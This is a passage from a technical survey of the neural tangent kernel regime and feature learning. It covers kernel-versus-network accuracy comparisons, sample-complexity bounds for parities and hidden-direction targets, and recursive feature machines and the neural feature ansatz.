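is much smaller than 1. Here ‖f₀ − y‖ is the distance the outputs have to travel, Df measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights, and D²f measures how quickly that response changes. For a model whose output starts at zero, multiplying the output by α divides the whole expression by α. The model then reaches the labels before its gradients have had time to change. The usual 1/√n scaling produces a large output scale implicitly, because n coordinated terms could push the output as high as √n.

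In one of their experiments, a network with 50 hidden neurons learned to imitate a network with three, from 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. Test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it matched that of the linearized model. Stopping training when test loss was lowest did not remove this increase. In a two-dimensional version, both small and large initial weights led to a nearly exact fit, but the neurons turned toward the three directions that generated the labels only when the initial weights were small.

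### Pretraining without new features

Developers often train a network on a large dataset and then adapt it to a task with few examples. The usual explanation for why this works is that the first stage produces useful features. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a LessWrong essay, argues that training could not produce such features in the fixed-kernel regime. A hidden neuron that detects cars would have to exist at random initialization, because training hardly changes what any single neuron computes. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, makes the same point about infinitely wide Bayesian networks, whose kernel also depends only on settings chosen in advance.

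The closed form shows what pretraining could still do. Let f₁ be the function learned on the first task, and let X₂ and y₂ be the data for the second. Then

f₂(x) = f₁(x) + K(x, X₂)K(X₂, X₂)⁻¹(y₂ − f₁(X₂)).

Pretraining leaves the kernel unchanged and affects the second task only through the starting function f₁. This helps if the second task has nearly the same answers as the first. But if the first stage learned a function g perfectly and the new task is −g, the pretrained model's error at every new input is exactly twice that of a model starting from zero. By contrast, a network with good features for g would only need to reverse the sign of its last layer.

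A commenter replied that a different starting function can still lead to a better solution when many functions fit the new data. The essay's author agreed and changed the claim from no transfer to the minimum possible transfer. Even with this change, the regime still explains pretraining poorly, because pretraining often helps on tasks whose labels have no fixed relation to the original ones. However, the argument applies to a kernel fixed at random initialization. A pretrained network whose weights barely change during fine-tuning would use a kernel that pretraining had already shaped.

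The critic also argued that NTKs predict about as well as trained networks on the original task, so it would be odd if feature learning were essential there.

### Trained networks compared with their kernels

In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora, Du and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an efficient method for computing the exact NTK of a convolutional network. They compared each kernel with a trained network of the same architecture and 1,024 channels per layer. Both used squared error, and neither used data augmentation or batch normalization, which rescales signals inside a network. Some architectures ended with global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image.

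| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The kernels were more accurate than trained networks at the shallowest depths, and without pooling they stayed slightly ahead up to six layers. Trained networks gained much more from depth. Pooling improved most of the kernels by more than ten percentage points, so a good part of an architecture's benefit doesn't depend on its features changing. The best kernel was still about six points less accurate than the best network. Arora and colleagues concluded that theory based on the NTK probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks.

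Chizat and colleagues found a much larger gap on the same dataset when they forced standard architectures into the fixed-kernel regime by multiplying their outputs by 10⁷.

| Widened network | Standard training | Linearized by output scale |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% |

Part of this gap comes from a failure of optimization. The linearized models reached only 61.0 and 55.0 percent accuracy on their own training data, because some directions in the linear problem were extremely slow to learn. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by solving the linear equations for their kernels directly. Chizat and colleagues also list two other methods with fixed features that scored 82.3 and 84.2 percent without data augmentation. Learned features therefore do have an advantage on CIFAR-10, but it is much smaller than 28 or 34 points.

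Lee and colleagues found that a wide residual network with 1,024 channels closely followed its linearization while training on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and they suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may operate in this regime. The close match shows only that this network, with its width, scaling and learning rate, was nearly linear in its weights. This is compatible with the position of Chizat and colleagues, who accept that very wide networks can behave this way but claim that the networks that perform well are far from this limit. Lee and colleagues also found that the mismatch grew with the size of the dataset, so a width that is large enough for 256 images may not be for millions.

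The essay's author summarizes another group's measurements on finite networks, in which the kernel solution trailed ordinary training by 0.5 percent on MNIST, 13 percent on CIFAR and 18 percent on part of ImageNet. If that summary is accurate, the critic's claim of near-equality holds mainly for easy tasks. These comparisons all involve image classification with networks from before 2022, so they provide little direct evidence about language models.

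### Small datasets and high dimensions

Fixed kernels can outperform trained networks when data are scarce. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, 2019) reports that a convolutional NTK beat ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, by 1 to 3 percent on CIFAR-10 with between 10 and 640 training images. On a standard collection of small classification and regression tasks, NTK classifiers beat both the corresponding finite networks and the previous best method, random forests, which average many decision trees. The kernels may do better because their output does not depend on one random initialization and so varies less. An NTK classifier also beat a linear one when both used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

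A fixed kernel may learn much less from high-dimensional inputs than its flexibility suggests. In *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*, Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022) studied data whose features are independent, or are linear mixtures of independent variables that spread over every direction of the input space. They proved that kernel regression with the NTK of a fully connected network makes the same predictions as a regularized linear model if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of features.

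This happens because almost all pairs of inputs become equally dissimilar. Suppose each input has 10,000 independent features that are each 1 or −1. If we multiply two inputs feature by feature and average the products, the result is 1 for an input with itself, but typically about 0.01 in magnitude for two different inputs. For different inputs, the kernel formula therefore matters only in a tiny range around zero, where a straight line approximates it well, so the curved part that would let the kernel learn nonlinear relations has almost no effect.

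Real images do not fill their input space this evenly, and Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues take the result mainly as a warning against using such simplified data in theory. They also cite earlier work in which a network with a small, fixed number of hidden neurons generates the labels. Nonlinear models can do far better than linear ones on that problem, so a very wide network in the fixed-kernel regime can do worse than a narrow one.

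## Functions that networks learn from far fewer examples than fixed kernels

For some targets, a network whose features change during training can learn from far fewer examples than any kernel chosen in advance. The limit on kernels follows from a few lines of linear algebra. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, uses this argument to derive minimum sample sizes for kernel methods and traces it back at least to work by Barron in 1993.

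### The limit on a fixed kernel

A kernel machine trained on n examples learns a weighted sum of the functions K(x₁, x), …, K(xₙ, x), and the labels affect only the weights. If the kernel and training inputs are fixed, every function the machine can learn is therefore in the span of these n functions, a space V with at most n dimensions.

Suppose the true function could be any of N targets g₁, …, g_N. Write ⟨g, h⟩ for the average of g(x)h(x) over all inputs, and suppose that each target has ⟨gⱼ, gⱼ⟩ = 1 and that any two different targets are orthogonal, meaning that ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ = 0. Let e₁, …, eₙ be an orthonormal basis of V. The functions in V can reproduce only part of gⱼ, so the squared error on that target is at least

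1 − Σᵢ⟨gⱼ, eᵢ⟩².

For each basis function eᵢ, the sum of ⟨gⱼ, eᵢ⟩² over all the targets is at most 1, because eᵢ has length 1 and the targets are orthogonal. Adding over the n basis functions gives at most n. The squared error averaged over the N targets is therefore at least

1 − n/N.

The bound holds even if someone chooses the coefficients knowing the true function, so a better training procedure can't avoid it.

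Parities make good targets for this argument. Let each input be a random string of 100 bits, each 1 or −1, and let the label be the product of three of them, such as x₃x₁₇x₈₀. Any two different parities are orthogonal, because their shared bits cancel when multiplied and the product of the remaining bits averages to zero. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits from 100. With 10,000 examples, a kernel machine has an average squared error of at least 1 − 10,000/161,700 ≈ 0.94, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. To reach an error of 0.1, it needs at least 145,530 examples.

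Far fewer examples are enough to identify the right bits. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong triples. After 40 examples, the chance that any wrong triple still fits is less than one in a million, and a program that tries all 161,700 triples would find the right one.

A kernel can still learn one particular parity easily if its designer knows that parity in advance. The kernel K(x, x') = (x₃x₁₇x₈₀)(x'₃x'₁₇x'₈₀) needs only one example. But no single kernel can learn most of the 161,700 targets this easily. The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network treats all input positions alike, so every triple is equally hard for it to learn, and the bound applies to each triple when averaged over random training sets. The bound does not apply to the path-kernel sum for a finite network, because its kernel depends on the labels and so different targets lead to different spaces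 of functions.

### One gradient step toward a hidden direction

Networks can learn from far fewer examples than fixed kernels when the target depends on only a few directions in the input space. The first gradient steps find those directions, leaving a much smaller problem. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) proved this in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* for inputs with d independent, normally distributed features. In the simplest case, the target is f*(x) = g(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector and g is a polynomial of degree p.

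Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, aσ(w·x + b), arranged in pairs that cancel so that the output starts at zero. Averaged over the inputs, the gradient of the squared error for a neuron with weights w and output weight a is

−2a × average of f*(x)x over the inputs for which the neuron is on.

Damian and colleagues first subtract the constant and linear parts of the labels. When w has length 1, the largest remaining term in the gradient is −2aHw/√(2π), where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of f*. The target changes only along the hidden direction u, so Hw is always a multiple of u. The first step therefore pushes every neuron along that line, whatever direction it starts in.

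If f*(x) = x₁² − 1, x has 100 features, and a neuron's weights all equal 0.1, then the average of f*(x)x over inputs that turn the neuron on is 0.0794 in the first coordinate and −0.0004 in each of the other 99. Damian and colleagues combine the first gradient step with weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and set the decay so that this step erases the weights' initial values. The neuron then responds almost entirely to x₁.

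After this step they keep the first layer's weights fixed, choose new random biases and train only the last layer. The rest of training is therefore an ordinary kernel problem, but in one dimension instead of 100. The new kernel treats two inputs as alike if they have similar values of x₁, even if the other 99 features differ completely. This is a simple case of abstraction, and the network makes its similarity-based predictions in a space that training created.

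Finding the hidden direction takes data because a gradient computed from n examples contains random error. In the example, this error is about 1/√n in each irrelevant coordinate, or √(99/n) in all 99 together. The total is 0.10 with 10,000 examples, slightly more than the useful part of the gradient, and 0.01 with a million. In general, the useful part is about 1/√d and the error about √(d/n), so n must be larger than about d² for the useful part to exceed the error.

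For a degree-p polynomial that depends on only r directions of a d-dimensional input, Damian and colleagues prove that a network can learn from about d²r + dr^p examples, compared with d^p for kernel methods. These rates omit constants and logarithms. With d = 100, r = 1 and p = 4, they are on the order of 10⁴ for the network and 10⁸ for kernel methods.

In an experiment with d = 10, the target was a degree-4 polynomial in one feature, and its quadratic part accounted for half of its variance. A linearized network and a model with random fixed features learned only the quadratic part. The network trained with the two-stage method brought its avoidable error close to zero with only 100 hidden neurons.

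The learned directions also help with other tasks. If a second target depends on the same r directions, retraining the last layer takes about r^p examples, however large d is. Pretraining in the fixed-kernel regime cannot provide this kind of transfer. In another experiment, networks pretrained on at least d² examples made progress on a new cubic target after a small number of examples. Networks with very little pretraining needed about d³ examples of the new target.

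Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analyzed the same first step when the numbers of examples, features and neurons all grow in proportion. A broad class of fixed kernels, including the NTK, can't beat the best linear predictor in this setting, much as Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues found. The first gradient step adds one dominant pattern to the weights, aligned with the linear part of the target. If the target is g(u·x), its linear part gives the direction u, and the network can then fit some of the curved part as a function of u·x.

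A small gradient step improves the features, but the model still can't beat the best linear predictor. Ba and colleagues prove that it can, for certain targets, if the step size grows with the square root of the width. They fit the last layer on a second, independent set of examples, which keeps the analysis manageable but differs from normal training.

### Finding the relevant bits of a parity

Parities are harder because no single bit of a uniformly random input correlates with the label. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by changing the input distribution. Half of their inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the k relevant bits are either all 1 or all −1, and k is odd, so each relevant bit equals the label. Over the whole distribution, each relevant bit has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and the irrelevant bits have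 none. With 1,000 examples, the random error in these correlations is only about 0.03, so counting how often each bit matches the label would reveal the relevant bits.

Daniely and Malach prove that the first gradient step gives some neurons large, nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and tiny weights elsewhere. Each of these neurons then roughly sums the relevant bits, and a combination of them can calculate the parity from that sum.

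They also prove that fixed features fail on the same data. For any N features with values between −1 and 1, and any limit B on the norm of the weights, some parity has a loss of at least

1/2 − √N·B/(2ᵏ√2).

The loss is the hinge loss, which is 1 for a model that always outputs zero. With 30 relevant bits, a million features and B = 1,000, the bound is 0.499, roughly the loss of a model that solves the easy half of the data and outputs zero on the uniform half.

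The theorem for the network uses gradients averaged over the entire distribution, so it doesn't bound the number of examples the network needs. It also requires k, the number of relevant bits, to be at most on the order of the tenth root of the input length. Ignoring constants, ten relevant bits would require inputs of ten billion bits. This is a limitation of the proof, and practical networks may do much better.

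In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of small network to learn parities of two, three or four bits from uniformly random strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits. For every combination of settings, with at least one of four step sizes, the networks solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least 20 percent of 25 random runs. Transformers and the narrowest networks also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples.

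The error usually stayed at chance level for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights changed steadily while the error stayed flat. A random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but none of their million runs of one setup finished unusually early.

The early signal comes from a weak correlation between the majority of the bits and products of a few of them. Suppose the label y is a parity of four bits among 101, and a ReLU neuron starts with every weight at 1, so that it is on when most bits are 1. The gradient for bit i depends on the average of y·xᵢ over the inputs for which the neuron is on. If bit i is relevant, xᵢ cancels a factor of y, so y·xᵢ is a product of three bits. Otherwise, y·xᵢ is a product of five. The majority correlates more strongly with products of three bits than of five, so the gradient's magnitude is about 0.0004 for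 a relevant bit and 0.00001 for an irrelevant one.

Measuring an average as small as 0.0004 takes millions of examples. By the dimension argument, a fixed kernel needs a similar number, because there are about four million parities of four bits among 101. On uniform inputs, then, this mechanism clearly reduces the model size needed, but it doesn't save many examples. A network with ten hidden neurons and 30 inputs has about 320 weights, so its tangent kernel at initialization has about 320 features, while there are 27,405 parities of four bits among 30. A machine with that fixed kernel can reproduce only about 1 percent of the average target, however many examples it gets, yet networks of this size learned such parities when their features could change.

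Barak and colleagues found networks that learned from far fewer than nᵏ examples, where n is now the number of bits. These networks used weight decay and went through a fixed training set many times. They first memorized the examples and generalized only much later, a delay that also occurs with modular addition. No theorem in the paper guarantees that so few examples are enough. The theorem for ordinary two-layer networks requires a special initialization and at least on the order of nᵏ examples in every batch.

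Gradient descent also has trouble with parities. To learn a parity of k bits among n from noisy labels, it needs a number of computational steps that grows like n raised to a power proportional to k, whatever the architecture. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ parities of ten bits among 100, far too many for this kind of learning. Without noise, 100 random examples would almost certainly identify the right one, and Gaussian elimination, an algebraic method, can find it quickly. So a network trained by gradient descent can fail to learn a task even when the rule is short and exact and there is plenty of data.

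### Simple terms that lead to harder ones

Adding simpler terms to a parity can make it much easier for a network. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three unknown bits among d:

h₁ = z₁z₂z₃

h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

Any method with fixed features needs at least on the order of d³ examples to learn either h₁ or h₂. A two-layer network can learn h₂ from a number of examples proportional to d, but it can't learn h₁ from that few.

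The predictions of a kernel machine trained with squared error are linear in the labels, so its prediction for h₂ is the sum of what it would predict for the three terms separately. Learning simple terms such as z₁ therefore doesn't help it learn z₁z₂z₃.

In a network, learning one term changes the gradient for the next. Take a neuron in a network learning h₂, and let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be its weights on the three relevant bits. Its activation function is eˢ, which makes the averages easy to calculate. At the start, the weights and the network's output are close to zero. The average of h₂z₁ is 1, so u₁ starts to change immediately. The gradient for u₂ is proportional to sinh(u₁), which is zero at u₁ = 0 but 0.52 at u₁ = 0.5. The gradient for u₃ is proportional to sinh(u₁)sinh(u₂), so it becomes substantial once u₁ and u₂ have both grown.

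h₁ has no first step. The push on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two sinh values. If the initial weights are about 1/√d, or 0.1 for 100 inputs, this product is about 0.01 instead of 1, and it shrinks as d grows. Experiments by Barak and colleagues show that networks can still learn such a parity, but the number of examples they need grows faster than d.

Abbe and colleagues turn this into a general condition, the merged-staircase property. A function has this property if its terms can be ordered so that each one introduces at most one new variable.

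| Function | New variables introduced by each term | Merged staircase? |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 2 | No |
| z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | No |

They prove that a two-layer network can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function has this property. The proof assumes that the network sees each example once and is scaled so that its features can change. In a simulation with 100 inputs and a four-step staircase, the network learned the terms one after another, starting with the simplest.

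The property is not quite sufficient. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄ has it, but swapping bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4 leaves the function unchanged. Training preserves this symmetry, so the network can't learn which bits belong together. Almost any other choice of coefficients removes the problem. The proof for the general case trains the two layers one after the other and uses an activation function of degree 2^(8P), where P is the number of relevant bits, which is over 16 million for three bits. Abbe and colleagues extend the result to smoother, more ordinary activation functions under a technical condition, and simple staircases like h₂ need much weaker assumptions.

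### Estimates for deeper networks

A hidden direction can also be hard to find. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, the second derivative is 6z, which averages to zero, so the term that drives the first step in Damian and colleagues' proof disappears. They estimate that for some such polynomials of degree p, gradient descent with a reasonable number of steps and neurons needs at least about d^(p/2) examples, or d^1.5 for a cubic. The estimate is heuristic because it treats random sampling errors as if an adversary had chosen them.

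Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, offer a simpler way to estimate sample sizes that also works for deeper networks. They study Bayesian neural networks, a common stand-in for very long training with noise, in which data reweight a random collection of networks by how well each one fits. They start from the probability that a random network agrees with the target before seeing any data. The lower this probability, the more data it takes for networks that agree with the target to dominate the collection. The required number of examples is at least roughly proportional to −log(probability). If the probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, learning takes on the order of 1,000 examples.

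Calculating this probability exactly is usually impractical, so Rubin and colleagues compare a few ways in which the neurons might produce the target and choose the cheapest. In a network with two hidden layers and the cubic target above, a network without feature learning has a cost of about d³. Alternatively, M of the N₂ neurons in the second hidden layer can specialize in the hidden direction, at a cost of

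Md + N₂/M.

The first term is the number of examples needed to make M neurons specialize, and the second is the number needed to build the output from only M useful neurons. With d = 100 and N₂ = 400, the total is smallest at M = 2, where it is 400 instead of 1,000,000. If the layer widths grow in proportion to d, so does the required number of examples. In experiments with several input sizes, the learning curves overlapped when plotted against the number of examples divided by d, as this predicts.

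By the same estimate, the network without feature learning has the advantage only when N₂ exceeds roughly d⁵, or ten billion neurons for d = 100. The method also applies to an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text. For a cubic target, the predicted number of examples required grows with the square root of the context length if the head learns features, and in direct proportion to the context length otherwise. Experiments agreed with the square-root prediction.

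Rubin and colleagues also predict and observe that, for a two-layer network on the cubic target, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d, more slowly than the d^1.5 that Damian and colleagues estimated. The two results are not directly comparable, because Rubin and colleagues count the examples needed once training has reached equilibrium, regardless of training time, which they warn can be long. Their argument is a heuristic built on a lower bound that becomes uninformative when networks overfit heavily. They have not yet extended it to general transformers or to several interacting features.

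### Data that already emphasize the relevant features

Most of these comparisons use inputs that vary equally in every direction, which is the worst case for a fixed kernel. Suppose a target depends only on x₁, and all 100 features have a standard deviation of 1. Then x₁ accounts for 1 percent of the average squared distance between two inputs, so a Gaussian kernel depends mostly on irrelevant features. If the other 99 features have a standard deviation of 0.01 instead, x₁ accounts for 99 percent of the squared distance. The same kernel then depends almost entirely on x₁, so the problem is nearly one-dimensional before any training.

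*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) addresses this dependence on the structure of the data, and its proofs divide the input into blocks of features, each with its own dimension. Learning features gives less of an advantage when the largest differences between inputs are also the ones that matter for the task. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, which may be one reason the best fixed kernels came fairly close to trained networks on CIFAR-10. When the largest differences are irrelevant, a kernel method can recover some of the advantage by learning from the data how to measure distance.

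## Kernels that learn which differences matter

Dividing the output of the earlier wide model by √n leads to the fixed-kernel regime, while dividing it by n lets the kernel change at every width. Powers of n between these two give intermediate cases. Let

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ)x / nᵃ,

with the same starting weights and the same training example, (1, 2). Solving the gradient flow for any a shows that the tangent kernel grows by a factor of √(1 + 4n²ᵃ/n²).

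| Width n | Kernel growth, a = 1/2 | a = 3/4 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 18% | 124% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 2% | 124% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.2% | 124% |

At any finite width, features vary on a continuous scale from fixed to changing. At infinite width, the growth disappears for every a below 1. At a = 1, the weights in the pairs that start at u = v = 1 rise to 2.06 at any width. The developer must also raise the learning rate in proportion to n, or the larger divisor would slow training to a halt.

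Yang and Hu (2021) worked out the corresponding scaling for deep networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. Their maximal update parameterization, or μP, scales each layer separately so that training still changes the features in every layer as the width goes to infinity. They proved that, within a broad family of scalings, any infinite-width limit in which training is stable and has an effect either keeps a constant kernel or learns features. The feature-learning limit is harder to use. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, point out that the standard theory describes the learned features only implicitly, through equations that refer to their own solutions.

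### The recursive feature machine

A kernel machine can also learn features without any network. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed an algorithm for this, the recursive feature machine. *Science* published a later version of the work in 2024 as *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*. The algorithm keeps a matrix M that defines the distance between inputs:

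1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.
2. Fit a kernel machine f with the kernel exp(−γ‖x − x'‖_M), where ‖x − x'‖²_M = (x − x')ᵀM(x − x').
3. At every training input, calculate the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), which lists how steeply the output changes with each input feature. Replace M with the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
4. Go back to step 2.

The product ∇f∇fᵀ is called the gradient outer product. Its entry in row j and column k is the slope in feature j times the slope in feature k, so the diagonal of the average holds the mean squared slopes. These gradients are taken with respect to the input, whereas the tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the weights. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) report in *xRFM* that ten rounds or fewer are typical, that users often take a square or fourth root of the average, and that they keep the round with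 the best accuracy on held-out data.

An example with four training points shows how the distance changes. The inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the label is x₁, and the kernel is the Gaussian exp(−0.1‖x − x'‖²_M). The first fit reproduces all four labels. At each point its slope is 0.81 in x₁ and ±0.16 in x₂. The label doesn't depend on x₂, so the slope in x₂ is an artifact of the kernel, which decreases with distance in every direction. Averaging the squared slopes over the four points gives the diagonal entries of the new M. The off-diagonal entries are zero because the products of the two slopes cancel across the points.

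| Fit | Weight of x₁ in the distance | Weight of x₂ | Prediction at (1, 3) | Prediction at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Second | 0.66 | 0.026 | 0.98 | 1.81 |
| Third | 0.76 | 0.000026 | 0.99998 | 1.68 |

The correct answers are 1 and 3. The learned distance almost completely solves the first problem, because (1, 3) differs from a training point only in x₂, but it doesn't solve the second, because a Gaussian kernel still can't extrapolate a straight line.

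M can also capture combinations of features. If the label depends only on x₁ + x₂ and the fit is good, all four entries of M are nearly equal, and two inputs are close under M whenever their sums are close.

The method needs a first fit that carries some trace of the relevant features, though even a weak trace can be enough. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) found that recursive feature machines learned a parity of four bits among 50 from 50,000 examples. With the same number of examples, a fixed kernel that treats all positions alike could reproduce at most 22 percent of the average parity. Recursive feature machines also learn modular addition, as *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) describes.

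### Accuracy on tables of data

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the algorithm on 121 classification tasks whose inputs are rows of a table, such as measurements of a patient.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.37% |
| Laplacian kernel, fixed distance | 83.76% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 82.70% |
| Random forest | 81.96% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

The first two rows use the same kind of kernel, so the 1.6-point difference between them comes from learning the distance. That gain is modest, and the kernel had most of its lead over the neural network without it. The recursive feature machines took 40 minutes in total, compared with five hours for the networks. These results do not extend to images or text, and the strongest competitors on tables have long been methods that combine many decision trees.

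A single matrix M applies to every input, which is a disadvantage when different features matter for different inputs. Beaglehole and colleagues give the example of a target that depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. The original algorithm would mark all seven features as relevant everywhere. Their xRFM first fits a quick model to a sample of the data and finds the direction in which the model's output varies most. It splits the data at the median along that direction and repeats the process until no group has more than a set number of examples, typically 60,000. It then trains a separate recursive feature machine on each group. In the example, it splits on x₀ and finds the right three features on each side.

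On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tables, xRFM had the best results of 32 methods on the 100 tasks with numerical targets and ranked third on the 200 classification tasks. On the numerical targets, it beat TabPFN-v2, a transformer pretrained for tables. That ranking may be out of date. *TabPFN-3* (2026), from TabPFN's developers, claims that their newest system beats every model outside the TabPFN family by a wide margin on another benchmark, TabArena.

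Other versions change the model around the matrix. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) analyzes a linear version that can fill in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes Deep RFM, which stacks several rounds like the layers of a network and applies an untrained random feature map after each one.

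### The match with trained networks

The first layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The squared distance between two inputs then becomes (x − x')ᵀWᵀW(x − x'), so WᵀW has the same role as M. Radhakrishnan and colleagues claim that training makes WᵀW proportional to the network's own average gradient outer product, and that the same holds for deeper layers with respect to their inputs. Later papers call this claim the neural feature ansatz and usually allow WᵀW to be proportional to a power of the average gradient outer product.

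The claim is easy to prove for a network f(x) = g(Wx) trained on a single input x₁, if only W changes and it starts from zero. Every gradient step adds a column vector times x₁ᵀ to W, so WᵀW is a multiple of x₁x₁ᵀ. The gradient of f with respect to its input is Wᵀ∇g, a multiple of x₁, so its outer product with itself is also a multiple of x₁x₁ᵀ.

With more examples, the evidence is mostly experimental. On four tasks that use photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation between the two matrices was between 0.970 and 0.998. In networks with five hidden layers trained on the 121 tables, the median correlation was above 0.85. One network detected lipstick with 90.79 percent accuracy, but its gradient matrix gave high weight to the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test image with one person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percent. Replacing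 the eyes lowered it by 27.22 percent, so the network was using the eyes, as the matrix had indicated.

Part of the agreement is automatic, however. By the chain rule, the gradient matrix of any network equals WᵀCW, where C is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to Wx. If W removes a direction, both matrices are zero along it, whether or not training caused W to remove it. One of the proofs by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, for ReLU networks with random later layers, holds for any first layer. It shows that the gradient matrix reflects what W preserves, but does not explain why training arrives at a useful W.

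The power in the formula also depends on the network's depth. Tansley, Massart and Cartis proved in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that in a linear network with L layers and suitably balanced starting weights, WᵀW equals the gradient matrix to the power 1/L. A direction that is 100 times as important as another in the gradient matrix is therefore 10 times as important in the first layer of a two-layer network, but only about 2.5 times as important in the first layer of a five-layer one.

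For nonlinear networks they give a counterexample. The function max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) needs only two ReLU neurons, one for each input, which makes WᵀW the identity matrix. With inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants, the gradient matrix is

¼ × [2 1; 1 2],

and no power of it is proportional to the identity. Adding a third neuron that reads x₁ + x₂ but has an output weight of zero makes the match exact without changing the function. Even without that neuron, the cosine similarity between the identity and the square root of the gradient matrix is 0.97, so a high score does not establish that two matrices are proportional.

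Tansley and colleagues also show that the gradient matrix can overrate unimportant features. In the function x₂ + 0.1cos(100x₁), the x₁ term adds or subtracts at most 0.1, but its slope is so steep that the matrix gives x₁ about 50 times the weight of x₂.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues replace the conjecture with a theorem. If training uses weight decay of strength λ and has converged, the pull of the decay on W exactly balances the pull of the loss. Multiplying that balance by Wᵀ gives

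WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ℓᵢ)xᵢᵀ,

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the input. To separate this formula from the ansatz, they designed a problem with the label 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ in which nearly every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, the output responds only to x₁ and x₂, so these dominate the gradient matrix. The network still needs larger weights for x₃ and x₄, whose product has the larger coefficient. The cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068 for the gradient matrix and 0.994 for the new formula.

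This dataset is deliberately extreme, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the new formula also generally matched the converged weights better, though it correlated poorly with them during most of training. Swapping it into the recursive feature machine barely changed accuracy on 120 tables (85.22 percent compared with 85.10 percent). Boix-Adsera and colleagues explain the similarity by showing that, for a common class of kernels, both matrices are sums over pairs of training examples and differ only in how they score each pair's likeness. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) instead offers the explanation that gradient descent itself aligns the weights with the gradients early in training.

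The ansatz is therefore a good approximation in many ordinary networks, but it does not always hold. Belkin makes a similarly limited claim in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn?*, where he describes a mechanism for "at least some" of how networks pay attention selectively.

### What a trained network's tangent kernel contains

The gradient matrix describes one layer at a time, while the tangent kernel covers all the weights. Researchers often measure how well a kernel suits a task by its alignment with the labels,

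yᵀKy / (‖K‖‖y‖²),

which equals 1 when the kernel matrix K is proportional to yyᵀ. In the earlier model f(x₁, x₂) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, which learned to use x₁ alone, training raises this score from 0.71 to above 0.9999 on the four corner points with label x₁. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, cites work by Atanasov, Baratin and their colleagues that found such alignment during the training of real networks.

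A kernel machine using the final tangent kernel sometimes predicts nearly as well as the network. Lin notes in the post *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* that nobody knows in general when this holds.

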